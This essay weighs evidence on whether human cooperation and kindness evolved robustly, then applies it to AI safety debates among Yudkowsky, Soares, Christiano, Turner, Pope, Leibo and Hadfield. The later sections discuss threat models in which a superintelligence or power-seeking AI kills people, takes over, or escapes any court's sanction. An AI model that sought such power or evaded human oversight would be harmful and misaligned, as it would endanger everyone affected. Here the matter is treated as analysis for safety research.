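Natural selection could hardly assemble a complex feature from rare genes, because each gene would seldom occur alongside the others that make it useful. Yudkowsky concluded that such features evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before selection strongly favours the next one that depends on it. He described human variety as a "thin froth" above a deep pool of what everyone shares.

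Men and women are the obvious exception, since their bodies differ in many coordinated ways. But Tooby and Cosmides point out that everyone carries nearly all the genes for both designs, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which one develops.

Tooby and Cosmides thought most other inherited differences were side effects of the fight against disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins of their hosts, so a child whose proteins differ from its parents' is harder to infect. They compared people to three houses with the same layout, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot eat the brick one, but the layout is the same for the people who live there.

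If this is right, a survey of 76 countries can find large differences in generosity and patience among people whose minds all share the same basic design.

### How shallow is human variety?

A small difference in the settings of a mental mechanism that people share can determine whether someone cooperates. Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of a mechanism for aggression that everyone has, but whose threshold varies by inheritance, so that some people have a "shorter fuse". The 3-point penalty on Ann's street deters someone who gives a neighbour's interests a weight of −0.3 but not someone who gives them a weight of −0.4, though their minds may otherwise work in the same way.

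Different inherited types can also coexist for a very long time. Bullies do well when most people give in to them, but when bullies are common they keep fighting each other, and timid people do better. Selection therefore favours whichever type is rarer, so neither disappears. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suspected that many human personality types persist this way. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that such types might exist, but thought that either a few genes or a person's circumstances would have to determine each person's type.

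Another reader objected that a gene does not have to become nearly universal before others can build on it. Suppose gene B gives people 5% more surviving children if they also have gene A, and otherwise has no effect. If 20% of people have gene A, gene B's average advantage is 1%, which is enough for it to spread in a large population. This objection weakens Yudkowsky's account of how complex features begin. It gives much less support to the idea that a finished feature needing 100 genes could exist in only some people, because reproduction would still separate those genes.

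In some animals, however, large sets of genes, called supergenes, stay together. A supergene often forms when a stretch of chromosome flips round, which stops it from mixing with the unflipped version. *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* describes a flipped stretch in the ruff, a wading bird, that contains up to 125 genes and determines which of three types a male becomes. Independent males are highly aggressive and defend small courts where they display to females. Satellite males form temporary alliances with them and join in the display, while Faeder males look like females and do not display.

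Supergenes affect social life in other species too. *The Fire Ant Social Chromosome Exerts a Major Influence on Genome Regulation* reports that one determines whether a fire ant colony has a single egg-laying queen or several. *Dynamic molecular evolution of a supergene with suppressed recombination in white-throated sparrows* links another to differences in aggression and parental behaviour among these birds.

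Yudkowsky's statement that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" in a sexually reproducing species is therefore too strong. But Tooby and Cosmides had considered linked genes, and wrote that nobody had observed even 20 interacting genes linked this way in humans. Studies of birds and ants don't change what has been observed in humans, so Tooby and Cosmides's conclusion may well hold for people.

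Complex features are also much easier to lose than to gain. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky's view on the same forum, summarises a contested book about recent human evolution. It accepts that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but notes that fish in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years. Smaller changes can happen even faster. A Russian scientist took only 40 years to breed foxes that enjoyed human company. People are therefore more likely to differ by lacking an ordinary human feature, such as remorse, than by having a complex new one.

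Experience creates further differences. The philosopher Brigandt (2024), in *Human Cognitive Diversity*, criticises the idea that evolution gave everyone a single mental design. Water fleas with the same genes may or may not grow a helmet-like head, depending on whether chemicals in the water indicate nearby predators. Human brains also develop in response to their surroundings, and people from different cultures sometimes use different brain regions for the same task. Brigandt cites Joseph Henrich's work showing that the individualistic psychology of educated Westerners, who tend to trust strangers, is unusual worldwide.

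Tooby and Cosmides also expected the same machinery to produce different results in different surroundings, so part of this disagreement is about how tightly evolution limits those results. The limits seem loosest for ideas. Yudkowsky told a reader that his principle does not apply to ideas and inventions, which people can change in many coordinated ways at once. An unusual belief about God was enough to make the zealot want to destroy power tools, without any unusual genes. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) notes that many cultures put sacred values above survival, the one aim that Hart's explanation of shared rules relied on.

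Human objectives may be more varied than human genes suggest. But biology cannot show what share of all possible objectives human objectives cover, because that requires comparing humans with other kinds of mind, and humans are the only species whose objectives researchers can ask about.

### What universal prohibitions can show

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this matters. Suppose that cooperation mechanisms are either robust or narrow. After an observation, we multiply the odds that they are robust by the probability of the observation if they are robust, divided by its probability if they are narrow.

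Nearly every known society has the basic prohibitions. Suppose first that all humans fit inside the range that a narrow mechanism can handle. Such widespread prohibitions would then be very likely under both hypotheses, with a probability of perhaps 0.95 if the mechanisms are robust and 0.90 if they are narrow. The ratio is about 1.06, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should raise their probability for robust mechanisms only from 50% to 51%.

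Now suppose that many humans fall outside the narrow range. Narrow mechanisms would then often fail, and the probability of finding the prohibitions nearly everywhere might be only 0.10. The ratio becomes 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the same person should give robust mechanisms a probability of 90%.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows which supposition is right. Let *c* be the chance that all humans would fit inside the range if the mechanisms were narrow. The ratio becomes

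0.95 / (0.90*c* + 0.10(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that humans all fit inside a narrow range (*c*) | Ratio | Probability of robust mechanisms, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 20% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 100% | 1.06 | 51% |

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that people are nearly clones should choose a high *c*, and so learn little from the universal prohibitions, while a lower *c* is right for someone who gives more weight to martyrs and zealots as evidence that people's values differ.

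Studying more societies would not solve the problem, because they would still contain only humans. People with very unusual objectives would be a better test, particularly those who lack something that most mechanisms for cooperation rely on, such as a fear of punishment.

The answer may also differ by mechanism. Shunning works on anyone who needs other people's company or trade, for whatever purpose, while sympathy works only on minds that feel it. The same human population could therefore be a fairly demanding test of shunning but no test of sympathy.

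### Is kindness an accident?

Some writers on AI have argued about these questions because they want to know how machines with unfamiliar objectives would behave. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. In *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), part of the online material for their book, they argue that human kindness depends on accidents of biology and history.

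Their explanation begins with our ancestors' need to predict each other. The easiest way for a primate to guess what another was thinking was to imagine being the other, using its own brain as a model. This imagining was never fully separate from the primate's own feelings, so people still wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain and would have to learn to predict people in some other way. Even intelligent aliens might lack general kindness. If their ancestors were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, they might have helped relatives according to exact degrees of kinship and never learned to feel friendly towards anyone else.

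Yudkowsky and Soares think culture added more accidents. They doubt that people would have turned against slavery without the Christian belief that God made all human beings. Religious campaigners were important to abolition in Britain, which fits this view, but we can't test whether some other belief would have had the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares call their evolutionary story a guess and admit that it is too simple.

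They also regard the differences between people as bad news. If natural selection were an engineer trying to make a species that reliably pursued a particular outcome, such varied results would suggest that its method was unreliable. This argument concerns the reliability claim and is compatible with Yudkowsky's earlier view that people are very alike, since human values could cover a tiny part of what is possible and still vary too much for an engineer who needs one specific result.

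How much this should worry an engineer depends on which values the engineer wants an AI to have. Upbringing does not reliably produce people who all share one religion, but it fairly reliably produces people who think it is wrong to rob a neighbour. The argument is therefore stronger against the hope that AI will share human values in detail than against the claim that it will reliably learn basic prohibitions.

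Even so, a failure rate that a human society can tolerate might be too high for very powerful machines. If each of 100 AI systems has an independent 1% chance of ending up without any restraint, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sweden could cope with 1% of its people committing most of the violent crimes partly because each could do only limited damage.

### Many causes or one narrow target?

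Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues that kindness may be less of a fluke than Yudkowsky and Soares think. He means only very small amounts of kindness, such as a willingness to spend a millionth of one's resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans seem to be at least that kind, although they also kill animals for food. A superintelligence with vast resources could leave people a decent life by giving up an even smaller share of them. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

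Yudkowsky has listed about ten things that helped make humans kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to understand others, and religion. Christiano thinks a long list of separate causes counts against the view that kindness is rare. Other minds would have different histories, but those would probably include some causes of kindness too.

The disagreement depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten possible causes and each has a 50% chance of being present in a given mind. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, only one mind in 1,024 will have none. About 89% of minds will have between three and seven of the causes, so humans are unlikely to be an extreme case. But if a mind needs all ten, only one in 1,024 will be kind. Christiano thinks the causes in Yudkowsky's list mostly add to one another, and nothing in the list suggests that all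 of them are necessary. The example assumes that the causes are independent and common, which may be false for machines.

Critics could also object that Christiano singled out kindness only because humans happen to have it. Any intelligent species might notice one of its own peculiarities and wrongly assume that other minds share it. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so humans' own kindness is not why they ask about kindness in AI. The objection would be fair if people expected AI to like art because humans do.

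This is a good reply, but it does not make humans a random sample of minds. A species has to cooperate on a large scale before it can build an AI, and kindness may help it cooperate. If so, kindness would be more common among the species that ask this question than among the machines they build.

Soares's main answer is that there are many ways to care about people, and few of them would be good for us. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), which he wrote with Yudkowsky, gives several examples. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They also accept that engineers might one day build an AI that wants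 to do what people mean, without having to list every human value.

Christiano and Soares could both be partly right. Some concern for others might be common among minds, while the kind that would give humans a good future is rare. Their dispute is close to the reliability claim, but it is about kindness, which requires more than the basic prohibitions do. Bilal can obey those prohibitions by leaving Ann and her tools alone, even if he has no idea what would make her happy. A mind might obey them without caring about her at all, though it would still need a recognisable idea of what counts as attacking her and which tools are hers.

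Soares also points out that kindness is only one way to win allies. A mind could instead have a long record of honesty, or make its intentions easy to check. This supports the tolerance claim, because minds without kindness could still cooperate. But such a mind would have less reason to cooperate once it no longer needed allies, so its cooperation depends on others having enough power to matter to it.

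Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who also work on AI safety, take a more hopeful view of the human evidence. They argue that humans are the only known general intelligences with values, so how people come to care about things is strong evidence about how minds form values. Theories about imaginary machines may be wrong from the start, whereas every person who loves a dog came to do so through a real process in the brain. They also argue that evolution shaped how people learn, and that each person's values then form during their lifetime.

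Turner and Pope also argue about reliability, but their argument does not require humans to cover much of the possible range. They want to find out how people become kind so that engineers can copy or adapt the process. Differences between people are useful for this because researchers can compare those who became kind with those who did not. Tooby and Cosmides similarly described inherited differences as natural experiments that reveal how the mind works.

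Many researchers doubt that the process would work in machines, since it may depend on a human brain, a human childhood or living among people of similar power. Supporters answer that the principles that keep birds in the air also apply to aeroplanes, even though no bird can lift a ton. The comparison is partly fair, but engineers understand those principles, and nobody has a comparably detailed account of how people acquire their values. The process can also produce bad results. Children in House and colleagues' experiment came to share as local adults did, and a child who learns from cruel adults may learn cruelty just as reliably.

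### Order without shared values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think this whole debate gives values too much importance. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they define a society as a group that stays stable because it has ways of resolving conflict. Its members have different objectives, and the researchers think argument will never remove all the differences. In their view, people can live together because they learn what is appropriate in each situation, and because others approve or disapprove of what they do. The researchers call these reactions sanctions, and define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through an established pattern of sanctions.

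Leibo and colleagues (2025) compare society to a patchwork quilt, with institutions as the stitches. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together if they follow the legislature's rules. The loser of a lawsuit may accept the verdict because the procedure was fair, while others may obey a law they hate because the state will enforce it. These people comply without agreeing with the decision itself. The researchers therefore want AI systems to learn the norms set by each community that uses them. They reject the search for a single set of human values to put into every machine.

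The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield made a similar case in a 2025 conference talk, *Alignment is social*. She argues that societies get self-interested people to behave well by classifying some behaviour as acceptable and some as unacceptable, not by giving everyone the same innate preferences. They do this through institutions that range from informal discussion to courts, and people adapt their behaviour to the result. Hadfield proposes training AI systems to recognise these classifications and justify their actions in debate, and using juries of ordinary people to oversee the systems.

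Leibo and colleagues, like Hadfield, argue for the tolerance claim. They are probably right that people can live together without agreeing about religion or the good life. But their examples all come from human societies, so the problem of range applies to their argument too. Sanctions work on people because people dislike disapproval and have money and freedom to lose. Leibo and colleagues also concede that peaceful disagreement often relies on widely shared rules of procedure and common condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes.

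One possible reply is that current AI systems are much less alien than the machines people once imagined. Earlier researchers worried about how to explain to a cleaning robot that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues point out that a system trained on huge amounts of human writing can already make this distinction, which makes it more likely to understand human norms. But understanding a norm is different from having a reason to follow it. A swindler, for example, can understand the norm against fraud and still commit it.

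The institutional approach also needs power to stay divided. In the 2025 paper, the researchers accept that some AI systems may seek power, and say the greatest danger is that one of them, or a small coalition of people and machines, will gain enough to dominate everyone else. They want several overlapping authorities to prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a machine capable enough to cut people out of its decisions. No court or neighbour could punish such a machine, so its treatment of people would depend on its own objectives.
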